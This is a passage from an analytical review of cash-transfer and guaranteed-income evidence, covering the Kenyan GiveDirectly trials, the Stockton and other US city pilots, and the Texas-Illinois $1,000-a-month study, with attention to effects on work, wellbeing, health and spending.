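Kenya went into lockdown in March 2020, soon after most of the two-year payments had finished. Interviewers phoned the households between late April and late June, and *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) compared the answers with those from 2019.

The extra profits from recipients' new businesses disappeared during the pandemic. Most of the businesses stayed open, but they earned no more than those in the control villages, where earnings from businesses outside farming had dropped by 71 percent since the previous autumn. Not all of this drop was due to the pandemic, because the phone survey took place in the lean months before the main harvest and the earlier survey came just after it.

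Recipients were still less likely to go hungry. In the control villages, 68 percent of households had gone hungry in the past month, compared with 57 percent in the twelve-year villages. The effect was about half as large in the other two groups. Recipients' families were also ill less often, and fewer had gone to a hospital.

Depression remained lower among both twelve-year and two-year recipients, but the effect was now clearly larger for the twelve-year group, who were still being paid. The effect for lump-sum recipients was no longer distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two monthly groups had been negligible in 2019, and became clear after the two-year payments had ended and hardship had increased. Because these two changes happened within a few months of each other, the trial can't show which mattered more.

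The payments protected people from hunger mainly when hunger was common. They reduced hunger in the lean season a year before the pandemic survey, when 39 percent of control households went hungry, but had no detectable effect after the 2019 harvest, when only 13 percent did. Banerjee and colleagues think this protection helps explain why recipients had been willing to open risky businesses. The payments did not make up for the lost earnings, and J-PAL concludes that a basic income was not enough to shield households from a shock of that size.

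### The earlier trial and the neighbors who got nothing

GiveDirectly's reputation for improving psychological wellbeing began with a smaller trial in Siaya. Haushofer and Shapiro first reported the results in 2013 and published them in full in 2016. Shapiro had co-founded the charity and was a director until 2012. Nine months after the transfers, household consumption had risen from $158 to $193 a month. Recipients also reported more happiness and life satisfaction, and less stress and depression.

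That trial paid some households in a village and not others, so the two researchers could compare recipients both with their unpaid neighbors and with people in villages where nobody was paid. When the researchers returned about three years after the program began, recipients owned more than either group. Their psychological wellbeing was better than that of their unpaid neighbors, but not clearly better than that of people in the unpaid villages.

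Critics concluded that most of the gains had faded and that the neighbors had become worse off, perhaps through envy or lost trade. The results could also reflect differences between the groups being compared, since the researchers had not surveyed the unpaid villages before the transfers and households had dropped out at different rates.

Later evidence makes lasting harm to neighbors' finances look less likely. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that in a larger program in the same county, both recipients and their neighbors were still spending more up to seven years later. However, this doesn't show whether neighbors who received no money were less happy.

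The twelve-year trial avoids most of this problem because it pays every adult who lived in the village at the start. People in nearby control villages could still have gained or lost. The researchers mostly found no sign of such effects, but the villages were too thinly spread for a strong test.

### What is known after 2020

The published results cover roughly the first two and a half years of the twelve-year payment, apart from the phone survey in 2022. GiveDirectly said in 2023 that researchers aimed to survey participants again after 7 and 12 years, but its June 2026 review of long-term research includes nothing newer from this trial. By the end, twelve-year recipients will have received about six times as much money as the other recipients. Nobody knows yet whether their wellbeing will keep improving or whether they will work less once they are better off.

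The newest long-run figures come from programs that paid once. Early, unpublished results from the larger Siaya program show recipients spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later. In Uganda, young people who received a grant earned more than a control group for up to four years. Their lead had largely disappeared after nine years, but it reappeared among men after twelve, when the pandemic hit and they were better able to keep their jobs. GiveDirectly, which has a fundraising interest in the conclusion, interprets this as evidence that cash builds resilience.

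### Why cash can create work in a poor village

Kenyan recipients didn't cut back on work, although the textbook income effect predicts that people with more money will work a little less. This result is typical of poor countries. A pooled analysis of 72 programs found that transfers increased labor supply on average, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in a Basic Income Earth Network news item (Knight, 2026).

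A likely reason is that many people in these villages could have earned more from their time if they had owned more tools, animals or stock. Only 13 percent of households had a bank account. The average control household owed less than one month's spending and had even less in savings. Cash let people buy what they needed to earn more per hour, which gave them a reason to work that offset the pull toward leisure. Niehaus and Suri (2024), in *Cash Transfers*, make the general point that a dollar can be worth more than a dollar to someone who has no good way to save, borrow or insure.

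Recipients who started businesses also had customers. All the adults in a village were paid at about the same time, and there were few shops, so a new kiosk could sell to neighbors who had just received money.

Both conditions are weaker in a rich country. More people there can borrow or save safely, so fewer good business ideas are held back by the lack of a small amount of cash, although many poor Americans also struggle to get credit. In the Kenyan control villages, self-employment made up more than 60 percent of working hours, and it was fairly easy to move from working in a neighbor's field to running a stall. Most workers in rich countries depend on an employer, and $500 a month isn't enough to open a grocery that can compete with a supermarket. Payments to a thousand people scattered across two states also don't bring any of them noticeably more customers. GiveDirectly cautions that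 the Kenyan results may not apply to high-income countries, and Niehaus and Suri expect the wider economic effects of transfers to vary a great deal from place to place.

A government facing AI job loss therefore can't count on cash to create new work as it did in Siaya and Bomet. For that to happen, a lack of money would have to be the only thing keeping displaced workers from profitable work, and customers would have to be willing to buy from them instead of from a machine.

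## What did Stockton and the American city pilots find?

Stockton's trial paid $500 a month for 24 months from February 2019. When the first-year results came out in March 2021, CBS News reported in *Experiment in guaranteed income leads to more work and better health* that guaranteed income "works". The final results, in West and Castro's *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023), are much less clear.

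The organizers mailed invitations to 4,200 homes in neighborhoods where the median household income was no higher than the city's median of $46,033. Households earning more than that could still take part. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 478 applicants. They randomly assigned 131 to receive the payments and 200 to the control group. Before the trial, recipients had a median income of $1,886 a month. About 40 percent had a job, and nearly a quarter were disabled.

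Some recipients belonged to a "storytelling" group who agreed to talk publicly about the money. West and Castro excluded 14 of them because their results differed from those of other recipients. After these exclusions and some withdrawals, the final analysis covers 110 recipients and 198 controls.

Participants reported their income every month by text message. Every six months they filled in a survey with the ten-question Kessler distress scale, 36 questions about physical and mental health, and questions about their jobs and how they would pay an unexpected $400 bill.

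### Mental health improved before the pandemic

| | Before or at first payment | February 2020 | February 2021 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress (10 to 50), recipients | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| Distress (10 to 50), controls | 20.8 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 21.0 |
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100), recipients | 64.4 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100), controls | 65.7 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 66.0 |
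| Could pay a $400 bill without debt, recipients | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Could pay a $400 bill without debt, controls | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

After a year of payments, recipients scored 3 points lower than controls on the distress scale. People who score under 20 are probably well and those who score 20 to 24 probably have a mild disorder, so the average recipient had moved just into the well range. In *Preliminary Analysis*, West, Castro Baker and colleagues (2021) put the difference at 0.28 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance but became significant when they adjusted for people's scores before the trial. Recipients also did better on five of eight other health scales, including energy, pain and emotional wellbeing.

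West and Castro found no significant effect on distress in the second year, most of which fell in the pandemic. But the averages in the table suggest that recipients kept their earlier advantage over controls. In February 2021, as the payments ended, recipients still scored 2.8 points lower on distress, though both groups had become more distressed by about the same amount. The second-year test held each person's February 2020 score constant, so it measured whether the gap had widened during the pandemic, and it hadn't. The gap disappeared by August 2021, six months after the payments stopped.

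A more serious doubt arises because recipients were more likely than controls to answer the surveys. In February 2020, before the pandemic reached Stockton, 87 of the 110 recipients completed the distress questions, but only 88 of the 198 controls did. By the end, about 55 percent of recipients and 35 percent of controls remained in the trial. West and Castro state that dropout was unrelated to group assignment, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also found, reassuringly, that people's characteristics before the trial did not predict who would leave, but as they acknowledge, nobody can check how the people who left were doing by then. They did not calculate Lee bounds, which would be very wide for the first-year result because the calculation would discard more than 40 percent of the recipients' answers.

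### Steadier incomes, mostly by arithmetic

West and colleagues reported in 2021 that recipients' incomes varied by 46 percent from month to month in the first year, compared with 68 percent for the control group. In the final paper, West and Castro give figures of 19 and 26 percent for the same year and don't explain the change. In the second year, the figures were 22 and 25 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

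The first-year difference is statistically borderline. West and Castro used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction, and got a p-value of 0.039. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

A fixed payment also lowers this measure automatically, because the measure divides the swings by average income. For someone who averages $1,900 a month, swings of 26 percent are about $490. Adding a steady $500 raises the average to $2,400, so the same $490 is about 21 percent. This effect accounts for most of the gap between the groups. Recipients' earnings may have been just as erratic as before, even though their total income was higher. The extra money still helps, especially for people one short paycheck away from missing a rent payment.

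In the first year, recipients also became better able to handle a $400 emergency, a highly significant result. The gap later closed because the control group caught up. Federal relief probably helped them, since most adults received payments of $1,200, $600 and $1,400 between spring 2020 and spring 2021.

### Did recipients find full-time work at twice the rate of others?

The best-known claim about Stockton is that recipients found full-time jobs at more than twice the rate of other people. It is based on gains in full-time work between February 2019 and February 2020. The share of recipients working full-time rose 12 percentage points, from 28 to 40 percent, while the share in the control group rose 5 points, from 32 to 37 percent.

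The ratio makes a small difference sound large. Recipients started 4 points behind controls and finished 3 points ahead, at 40 percent compared with 37. In a group of about 100 recipients, the 7-point difference in gains amounts to about seven people. If about 90 people in each group answered, the final 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. West and colleagues reported these figures descriptively, without a significance test. On the program's own website, SEED's *Employment* nonetheless presents them as evidence that recipients used the $500 to find full-time work.

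West and Castro did test employment, but with a broader measure. They counted full-time workers, part-time workers, and stay-at-home parents and caregivers as employed, and excluded people who were retired, disabled or studying. Only 111 people remained in the first-year comparison. Recipients had a higher employment rate that year, but the difference was not statistically significant then or at any later point. The published statistics imply a first-year gap of roughly 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 22 points higher for recipients.

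The interval is too wide to show that the money helped people find work. It makes a large fall in employment unlikely, but only under West and Castro's definition, which counts a person who quits a job to look after a parent as employed. Tubbs, the mayor who launched the trial, told the public broadcaster KQED that "people did not stop working". The results are consistent with that, but the trial was too small to establish it.

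### Larger and differently designed trials

Baby's First Years enrolled 1,000 mothers living below the federal poverty line in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities. It gave them either $333 or $20 a month for more than six years, starting shortly after a birth. Landry reports no significant effect on the mothers' stress, depression or anxiety. Mothers who received $333 worked fewer hours in the first months of the pandemic. According to AEI's *Free Cash to Poor Families Isn't Helping the Kids*, they also spent more money on their children and slightly more time on learning activities with them, but the newest results, from when the children were four, show no effect on language, social and emotional skills or executive functioning.

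The Compton Pledge, in Los Angeles County, paid 695 low-income households about $500 a month for two years from 2021, with 1,402 households in the control group. In *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (2024), Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues found that housing became more secure, but found no overall effect on psychological or financial wellbeing. Recipients' earned income fell, though less among women than among men, but Landry reports that single mothers worked 30 percent more hours. The researchers surveyed only 1,074 of the 2,097 households.

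In Chelsea, Massachusetts, a program called Chelsea Eats paid about 1,000 households $200 to $400 a month, depending on household size, for nine months. The share of people who said they were anxious or depressed did not change, and the trial was large enough to rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points. Landry found no sizable effect on work. But hospital records showed 27 percent fewer emergency room visits among people who won the lottery for payments. The drop was concentrated among people who had not answered the surveys, so the surveys alone would not have shown it.

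One-time payments have done no better. For *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz and colleagues (2022) gave 5,243 Americans in poverty $2,000, $500 or nothing and surveyed them over the next 15 weeks. Recipients spent more, but the researchers found no improvement in survey measures of their finances, psychological wellbeing or health. Their preferred explanation is that the payments drew recipients' attention to their needs but were too small to meet them.

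Los Angeles ran the largest city pilot with published results. It paid $1,000 a month for a year to 3,202 people in deep poverty, at a cost of $38.4 million. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) reports that recipients were more likely to leave abusive relationships and had lower rates of partner violence at 18 months. But the evaluation relied on surveys and lost 55 percent of its sample, a higher rate than in most of the small pilots.

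Oakland's pilot, with 300 recipients and 360 controls, had results similar to Stockton's. Full-time employment rose from 15 to 26 percent among recipients and from 14 to 18 percent among controls. In Fresno, employment did not change.

The newest reports come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where pilots partly funded by Google paid participants roughly $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reporter who followed several recipients, described them in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). One was a community college student with a toddler, who took in her mother and sister after her grandfather died. Others could afford a restaurant meal or a child's birthday trip to an amusement park. Tan thought these small things made all the difference to the recipients, though they would not appear in economic data. The account gives no measured outcomes,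 so it describes how people used the money but not how they would have managed without it.

### How many pilots have run, and what the small ones show

Counts of American pilots depend on the definition. The Economic Security Project counts more than 250 over the past decade, in 40 states and the District of Columbia. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Guaranteed Income* (2025) reports more than 150 pilots and programs since 2017. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew, counts fewer, 122, because it includes only temporary programs that began between 2017 and 2025 and whose payments did not depend on what recipients did.

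Most of these pilots provide little evidence about the effects of cash. Corinth and Mayhew found published results on individuals for only 52 of the 122. Of those, 35 used random assignment, and 30 of the 35 reported effects on employment. Across those 30, the cash raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients (Los Angeles, Chelsea, Compton, and the Texas and Illinois study), it lowered the share by an average of 3.2 points, which means the average effect in the other 26 was a rise of about 1.4 points.

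Chance explains much of the variation among the small pilots. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. A pilot of that size, with a control group of similar size, has a margin of error on employment of about 11 percentage points if everyone answers the survey, and about 14 with typical dropout. The estimates range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20.

Chance alone would produce as many disappointing results as flattering ones, but the flattering ones get more attention. A small pilot can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the significant results that reach the news tend to be overestimates. Vivalt, who helped lead the Texas and Illinois study, complained in The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* that the press prefers small pilots with positive results to larger and more credible studies. Peer review often doesn't correct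 this, because evaluators publish many of these studies outside academic journals, as Indiana University's review *Effects of Recent Guaranteed Income Pilots in the United States* (2025) notes.

Uneven dropout can distort results on work, as it may have distorted Finland's mental health survey. Suppose that 40 percent of both groups work full-time, and that recipients answer at the same rate whether or not they work full-time. If only 36 percent of controls with full-time jobs answer, perhaps because they are busy, compared with 50 percent of other controls, the survey will show full-time employment of 40 percent among recipients and 32 percent among controls. Overall, 44 percent of controls in this example answer, the same as in Stockton after a year. Nobody knows whether the controls who didn't answer in Stockton were the busy ones. If they were mostly people in trouble, their absence would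 instead make the payments look less useful than they were.

Across the pilots that Corinth and Mayhew could check, the average dropout rate was 37 percent. Large pilots can have high dropout too, as Los Angeles and Compton show, so Corinth and Mayhew's figure of −3.2 points also needs caution. Landry, who works for an institute that supports guaranteed income, pooled trials in which the treatment and control groups had similar dropout rates. He estimated that for every hundred people who receive a typical transfer, about one stops working, and that average hours fall by about half an hour a week. The two analyses differ on the size of the effect, but both point to a small fall in work, and neither supports the idea that cash helps Americans into jobs on average.

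Only about one in eight of the Stockton homes that received an invitation replied. The lottery included only applicants, so volunteering can't explain a difference between the groups, but the results describe only the kind of people who applied. People with a plan for the money may have been more likely to apply, and West and Castro note that some residents didn't apply because they feared losing other benefits.

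A pilot without a control group can appear to help even if the payments had no effect, because people tend to apply when money is unusually tight and many would have recovered anyway. The Economic Security Project reports, for example, that 30 percent of recipients in Austin had better jobs or higher pay six months after the pilot ended, but gives no figure for similar people who got no payments.

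### How evaluators and supporters reply

West and Castro argue that their second-year results are weak evidence about guaranteed income in normal times. They suggest that dropout left too few participants to detect an effect, or that $500 a month was too little to offset the pandemic. Supporters make a similar point about Baby's First Years. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty group, notes that the $333 payment did not rise with inflation or with the number of children in the family. The study's researchers, writing for J-PAL, also think the sum may have been too small, and add that mothers described the money as deeply meaningful even though their stress scores did not improve.

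The argument that the payments were too small is partly convincing. Compton's payments were only about $100 a month for each person in the household, and raised household income by about 13 percent. Landry adds that recipients spend cash on many different things. If one person in ten uses it to deal with a health problem, even a large benefit for that person will barely change the average. But he also thinks powerful effects should have appeared despite these limitations, and calls the lack of improvement in economic stress "particularly dispiriting", because cash ought to relieve stress about money.

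The Economic Security Project now argues more narrowly that cash helps most during transitions, such as a birth, a layoff or leaving prison, and that averages over everyone hide this. In Flint, Michigan, a program pays pregnant women $1,500 and then $500 a month for the baby's first year, and premature births there fell by 18 percent. In a pilot for fathers in Columbia, South Carolina, full-time employment stayed near 40 percent among recipients but fell from 37 to 23 percent in the control group.

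The idea is plausible, since $500 matters more in the month a paycheck stops than in an ordinary month. But much of the support for it comes from searching back through pilots with weak average results for situations where recipients did well, and such a search will usually find some by chance. Researchers could test the idea better by choosing the transition in advance and randomly assigning payments among people going through it, including people who have just lost their jobs.

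## What did $1,000 a month for three years do in Texas and Illinois?

The Texas and Illinois study is probably the most reliable evidence on how extra cash affects low-income adults in a rich country who can still find work. It had about eight times as many recipients as the Stockton study, and 96 percent of participants answered its last main survey. Recipients worked somewhat less, spent more, and felt better for about a year.

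Two nonprofits ran the program, one in ten Texas counties in and around Dallas and the other in nine counties in northern Illinois, including Chicago. They mailed about 1.1 million invitations, and about 39,000 people responded with an application survey. Other applicants came through social media and an app for checking food stamp balances. The nonprofits turned away people in subsidized housing and people on federal disability benefits because they might have lost this aid and struggled to get it back. The results therefore leave out many of the Americans who find it hardest to work.

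The researchers selected 3,000 of the 14,573 eligible applicants and paid each of them $50 a month while enrollment continued. They held the lottery for the larger payment in October 2020, after all 3,000 had joined. By then they knew who answered surveys reliably and could make the two groups similar in this respect. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 stayed on $50. The average participant was 30 years old. About two thirds were women, 57 percent had children at home and 58 percent had a job. Household income had averaged about $29,900 in the year before enrollment.

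Interviewers surveyed participants in mid-2022 and mid-2023. The team also used monthly online surveys, time diaries kept on a phone app, and state wage records. The 19th (2024) reports that 155 people also gave in-depth interviews. Vivalt and colleagues combined the two main surveys into one estimate, weighting 2023 at 70 percent and 2022 at 30 percent, partly because they expected effects to build up and partly to avoid the worst of the pandemic. Their main results therefore describe people who had been receiving the money for one and a half to two and a half years.

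### Four fewer in a hundred had a job

The best estimate, from the January 2026 revision of the paper, is that the payments lowered the share of people with a job by 4.1 percentage points. The first version, from July 2024, gave a fall of 2.0 points and a $1,500 fall in yearly income, and people still often quote those numbers.

| Source | Controls with a job | Effect of the payments | 95 percent confidence interval |
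|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to 0.1 |
| State wage records | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Both combined | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |

The surveys and the records count different jobs and cover different people. The records miss much gig work, so they would exaggerate the fall in employment if recipients had moved from ordinary jobs to gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign of this. Recipients' survey answers may instead have understated the fall. The records also cover only 1,907 participants, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so part of the difference between the estimates could be chance.

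The combined estimate uses records for people the researchers could match to them, and survey answers for those who had not agreed to share their records. By this estimate, about four in every hundred recipients were out of work but would otherwise have had a job, though the true number could be as low as one or as high as seven.

Working hours fell by 1.3 a week in the surveys, 1.4 in the phone diaries and 1.5 in separate questions about time use. The control group averaged 30 hours, counting people without a job as zero. Most of the fall came from people not having a job. Members of the control group who had a job worked about 41 hours a week (30.3 ÷ 0.74), so even the survey's 2.3-percentage-point fall in employment would account for 0.9 of the 1.3 hours.

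Low-paid jobs often come with fixed hours, which may explain why people left their jobs instead of cutting their hours. Before the payments began, 44 percent of participants with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours. Recipients tended to leave their main job, which suggests that the money didn't mostly free people from a second one.

Partners seem to have reduced their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Together, recipients and their partners worked 2.5 fewer hours a week than their counterparts in the control group. This result is less certain than the one for recipients alone, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and the difference is not statistically significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

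The employment gap between recipients and controls grew as the program went on, perhaps because recipients were losing touch with the labor market or gradually finding other uses for their time. The gap seemed to narrow toward the end. Recipients did more to look for jobs in the final year, and in some of the last quarters the difference in employment was no longer statistically significant. In state records from the months after the payments stopped, fewer recipients than controls were working, but the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. The payments did not clearly push people out of work permanently, but a longer follow-up would be needed to rule that out.

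Recipients who were in their twenties at the start reduced their work more than those in their thirties, whose work barely changed. People without a bachelor's degree also reduced their work and income more than graduates did. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that some younger recipients were studying, because the estimates for college education are higher in this group, but those estimates are not statistically significant. The transfers reduced earnings more in households above the poverty line than in households below it. Men and women did not clearly differ. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, because dividing the sample leaves fewer people in each group and creates many comparisons to test.

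The team asked members of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American economists, to forecast the results. On average, the economists predicted the fall in work fairly accurately, but they were too optimistic about hourly wages and education and underestimated how much effort recipients would put into finding jobs.

### Twenty-eight cents for every dollar

Excluding the payments, participants' income fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5 percent. Nearly $1,600 of this was lost wages. The wage estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a loss of about $3,400 to a gain of about $200.

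Household income fell by more than participants' own income. When interviewers asked for total household income in a single question, the answers implied a fall of $4,300 a year. Vivalt and colleagues think this is too high, because a similar question about participants' own income implied a fall of $2,400, while more detailed sources showed a fall of $1,800. They assumed that the household figure was exaggerated in the same proportion and scaled it down to about $3,200 (4,300 × 1,800 ÷ 2,400).

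Recipients got $950 a month more than controls, or $11,400 a year. Their households earned $3,200 a year less than control households, which gives a marginal propensity to earn of 28 cents less for each extra dollar received. Recipients' own earnings account for 16 of the 28 cents ($1,800 divided by $11,400), close to the 13 cents in Dana's example. The earnings of partners and other adults in the household account for the other 12.

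These figures depend on the scaling and on the assumption that recipients saved nothing. Without the scaling, the household loss would be 38 cents per dollar. People who save part of the money will probably take some of their time off later, so economists divide the lost earnings only by the part they don't save. If recipients had saved $5,000 over the three years, that part would be about $9,700 a year and the loss would be 33 cents per dollar. The data suggest that they saved much less than this.

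Recipients were still much better off. A household that receives $11,400 and earns $3,200 less has $8,200 more to live on. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, and recipients' incomes rose during the trial even when the transfers aren't counted. Incomes rose more in the control group, where household income averaged about $48,200 in the later surveys.

### Mostly leisure, and no better jobs

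Vivalt and colleagues found very little evidence that people who worked less used the time to study, look after children or hold out for a better job. Doing so might have helped them recover some of the lost earnings later.

On randomly chosen days, participants logged their activities in 15-minute blocks. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, along with non-commuting travel and a mix of other activities. The diaries are precise enough to rule out all but small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement. Participants also recorded whom they were with. Recipients did not spend measurably more time with friends, with their children or alone. They spent less time with their boss, the only difference that stood out, but this could be chance because the team tested so many categories.

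Employed recipients did not have better jobs than employed people in the control group. The researchers asked 35 questions about pay, benefits, training, job security and daily life at work, and combined the answers into an index. The results rule out an improvement in the index of more than 0.022 standard deviations, which is close to zero, and a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. The payments could have changed who was employed, and so whose jobs were compared, but employment fell by 4 percentage points, which is too little to distort the comparison much.

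Recipients' spells without a job also lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the control group's, which averaged 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to apply for a job but sent fewer applications, so they seem to have been choosier. The jobs they ended up with were no better, although in theory people who can afford to wait find work that suits them better. There was no clear rise in college study or in the number of people who started a business, though more recipients were interested in starting one.

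A less expected result is that recipients were more likely to report a disability or health problem that limited the work they could do. The share was 28 percent in the control group, and the payments raised it by an estimated 4.2 points. Recipients may have seen doctors more often and received diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. People who have stopped working may also be more inclined to describe themselves as disabled, because others accept that as a reason for not working. The difference was no longer significant by the last survey, which fits the explanation about diagnoses a little better if treatment had begun to help. Some of the gap may not be an effect of the money, because 34 percent of future recipients already reported a disability before the payments started, compared with 31 percent of controls. It is unclear how fully the statistical adjustments removed this difference.

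### Where the money went

Recipients reported spending $284 a month more than controls, who spent an average of $4,169. Almost half of the increase, $133, went on everyday goods and services such as food, clothes, phone bills and outings. They also spent $44 more on education, health and children, $41 more on cars, furniture and appliances, and $32 more on housing. The remaining $34 went mainly on gifts and loans to family and on charity.

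This accounts for only 30 cents of each dollar. Lower earnings explain another 28 cents, and recipients' net worth hardly changed, so 44 cents are unaccounted for. People tend to forget purchases when they answer surveys. Adjusting for the usual underreporting in each spending category reduces the gap to 25 cents, and Vivalt and colleagues think recipients spent most of that too.

In standard economic theory, people who know that their payments will end in three years save most of the money to spend over the rest of their lives. Under the usual assumptions, they would spend only about $95 more a month. Recipients plainly did not do this, since their savings rose only slightly and their debts rose too. Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) took this as a sign that the money went where people most needed it. That may well be right, but the added debt also meant that recipients had no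 larger cushion than controls when the payments stopped.

### Feeling better for a year

The same team studied participants' health in *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026). They found that stress and mental distress fell and food security improved in the first year, but these gains then disappeared. The paper shows most yearly results only as charts, but J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Health Outcomes* gives first-year figures from the 2024 version. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* add a measure of how participants felt about their finances.

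| Recipients compared with controls | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (0 to 40) | 0.64 points lower | No clear difference | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Mental distress (0 to 24) | 0.70 points lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Food security (0 to 6) | 0.30 points higher | Gain fading | No clear difference |
| Financial wellbeing | Nearly 8% higher | 6% higher | About the same |
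| Subjective wellbeing | Higher | Slightly higher, not significant | Slightly lower, not significant |

Stress scores had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the first-year improvement was about 0.1 standard deviations. Miller and colleagues call this fairly large, but it would move a person from the middle of the control group to being less stressed than about 54 percent of that group. Food security improved by about 0.14 standard deviations. Mental distress fell by perhaps 0.15, but this figure is rough because J-PAL reports an average distress score of 9.4 for the control group and the revised paper reports 6.3.

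Gains in subjective wellbeing also faded. Vivalt and colleagues measured satisfaction with life as a whole, satisfaction with parts of it such as health and free time, and the balance between good and bad feelings. In the first year, recipients scored higher than controls on all three. In the second year the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly below controls, though that could easily be chance.

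The team notes that it might have reached a different conclusion if it had followed people for only one year. Many of the American city pilots, including Chelsea's and Los Angeles's, paid people for a year or less, so they could not have shown whether a gain would last into a second year of payments.

Both papers also report estimates that pool all three years, which are easy to misread. For the pooled mental health index, the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.03 standard deviations. But where a question appeared in both the monthly surveys and the main interviews, the first year received only 6 percent of the weight (20 percent of the monthly surveys' 30 percent share). A first-year gain of 0.1 standard deviations followed by no gain would appear in the pooled figure as 0.006. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that the payments did not improve mental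 health in 2022 and 2023, but almost no evidence about the first year, when recipients did feel less stressed.

### No better physical health, but more medical care

Physical health did not improve by any measure the team used. Participants rated their own health, counted the days they had felt well and reported how far pain or illness limited them. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.02 standard deviations in an index of these answers. Miller and colleagues also had blood samples from 1,206 participants and found no improvement in blood sugar, cholesterol, blood pressure or signs of inflammation. The blood tests are less reliable than the surveys, because 63 percent of invited recipients gave a sample, compared with 55 percent of controls. Most people gave their samples two to four months after the payments ended, but several of these measures change slowly.

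The participants were young adults, and three years may be too short for money to change their blood pressure. But richer people in the same sample were healthier, and by that pattern an extra $11,400 a year should have raised the index of self-rated physical health by about 0.08 standard deviations. The trial's upper limit was 0.02. Much of the link between income and health probably exists because illness reduces what people can earn. Some of it may also reflect income in childhood, or benefits that take decades to appear.

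Recipients used more medical care. They spent about $20 a month more on it, and the share who had seen a dentist in the past year rose by 5 percentage points, from 48 percent. They made 19 percent more emergency room visits and had 23 percent more hospital stays, though the latter increase is of borderline statistical significance. In Chelsea, by contrast, emergency visits fell. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients in Texas and Illinois could better afford their share of the bill.

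Yet recipients did not say that care had become easier to afford. They saw dentists more often than controls, for example, but were if anything more likely to say they had skipped dental care because of the cost. Recipients may have learned at a first appointment how much more treatment they needed.

Drinking may also have led to some of the hospital visits. In the revised paper, recipients had about 36 drinks a month, compared with 32 in the control group. But the share of recipients whose drinking interfered with their responsibilities fell, by 20 percent according to OpenResearch. Axios cited that fall in 2024 when it reported that families who received cash drank less. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the safest conclusion is that the money did not cause a large increase in alcohol problems.

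Cash was an expensive way to get people more medical care. Miller and colleagues calculate that Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income Americans, raises medical spending by about seven times as much as the payments did and costs around half as much per person. A dollar spent on Medicaid therefore leads to nearly 14 times as much additional care as a dollar of cash. The researchers conclude that a government that mainly wants to improve health should pay for healthcare directly. Recipients had many other uses for the money, and because the payments were unconditional, they could decide which came first.

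In April 2022, before the last survey, 41 economists forecast seven of the trial's health results. For four of them, including general health and exercise, the average forecast was more optimistic than any value in the trial's confidence interval. The economists also expected hospital stays to fall.

### Lost work or valued time?

Vivalt and colleagues say their results support both sides of the debate over cash transfers. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a fall in work is a drawback when people choose to work less.

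The trial is discouraging if the purpose is to help people support themselves. Critics can point out that recipients and their partners worked a fair amount less, and that this fall in work "does not appear offset by other productive activities", according to the paper's summary. Recipients did not get better jobs or clearly gain more education, and their physical health did not improve. Each dollar a government pays to poor households would also raise their incomes by only 72 cents, because they earn 28 cents less.

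A benefit can also be designed to increase work. Paycheck Plus, a trial in New York, offered low-paid adults without dependent children a larger tax credit if they worked. It raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in its second and third years, although a second trial in Atlanta found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The credit raised the reward for working as well as people's incomes. People with no earnings got nothing, so it would be little help to someone who could not find a job.

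The other interpretation is that people who worked less valued the time more than what the wage would have bought. The payment did not shrink as people earned more, so working less meant giving up the full wage for those hours. Vivalt and colleagues argue that policymakers should take this into account, because recipients showed by their choices that they prize time away from work. OpenResearch likewise emphasizes that recipients had more freedom to make decisions that suited their lives, but concedes that $1,000 a month "could only do so much" about chronic illness, a lack of childcare or high rents.

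This argument shows that some recipients preferred more free time to more pay, at least given the jobs open to them, but not that the free time made them happier. If free time had made them happier, one might expect their wellbeing to have risen as they cut back further on work in the second and third years. Instead, it returned to the control group's level while the gap in work between the two groups grew.

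The averages can't answer the question because so few people stopped working. Suppose leaving work raised the wellbeing of those four people in a hundred by half a standard deviation, a large improvement. The average for all recipients would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for the trial to detect. An equally large drop in their wellbeing would also go undetected. The trial therefore gives good evidence about how people feel when they have more money and mostly keep working, but very little about how they feel when they live on a payment without a job.

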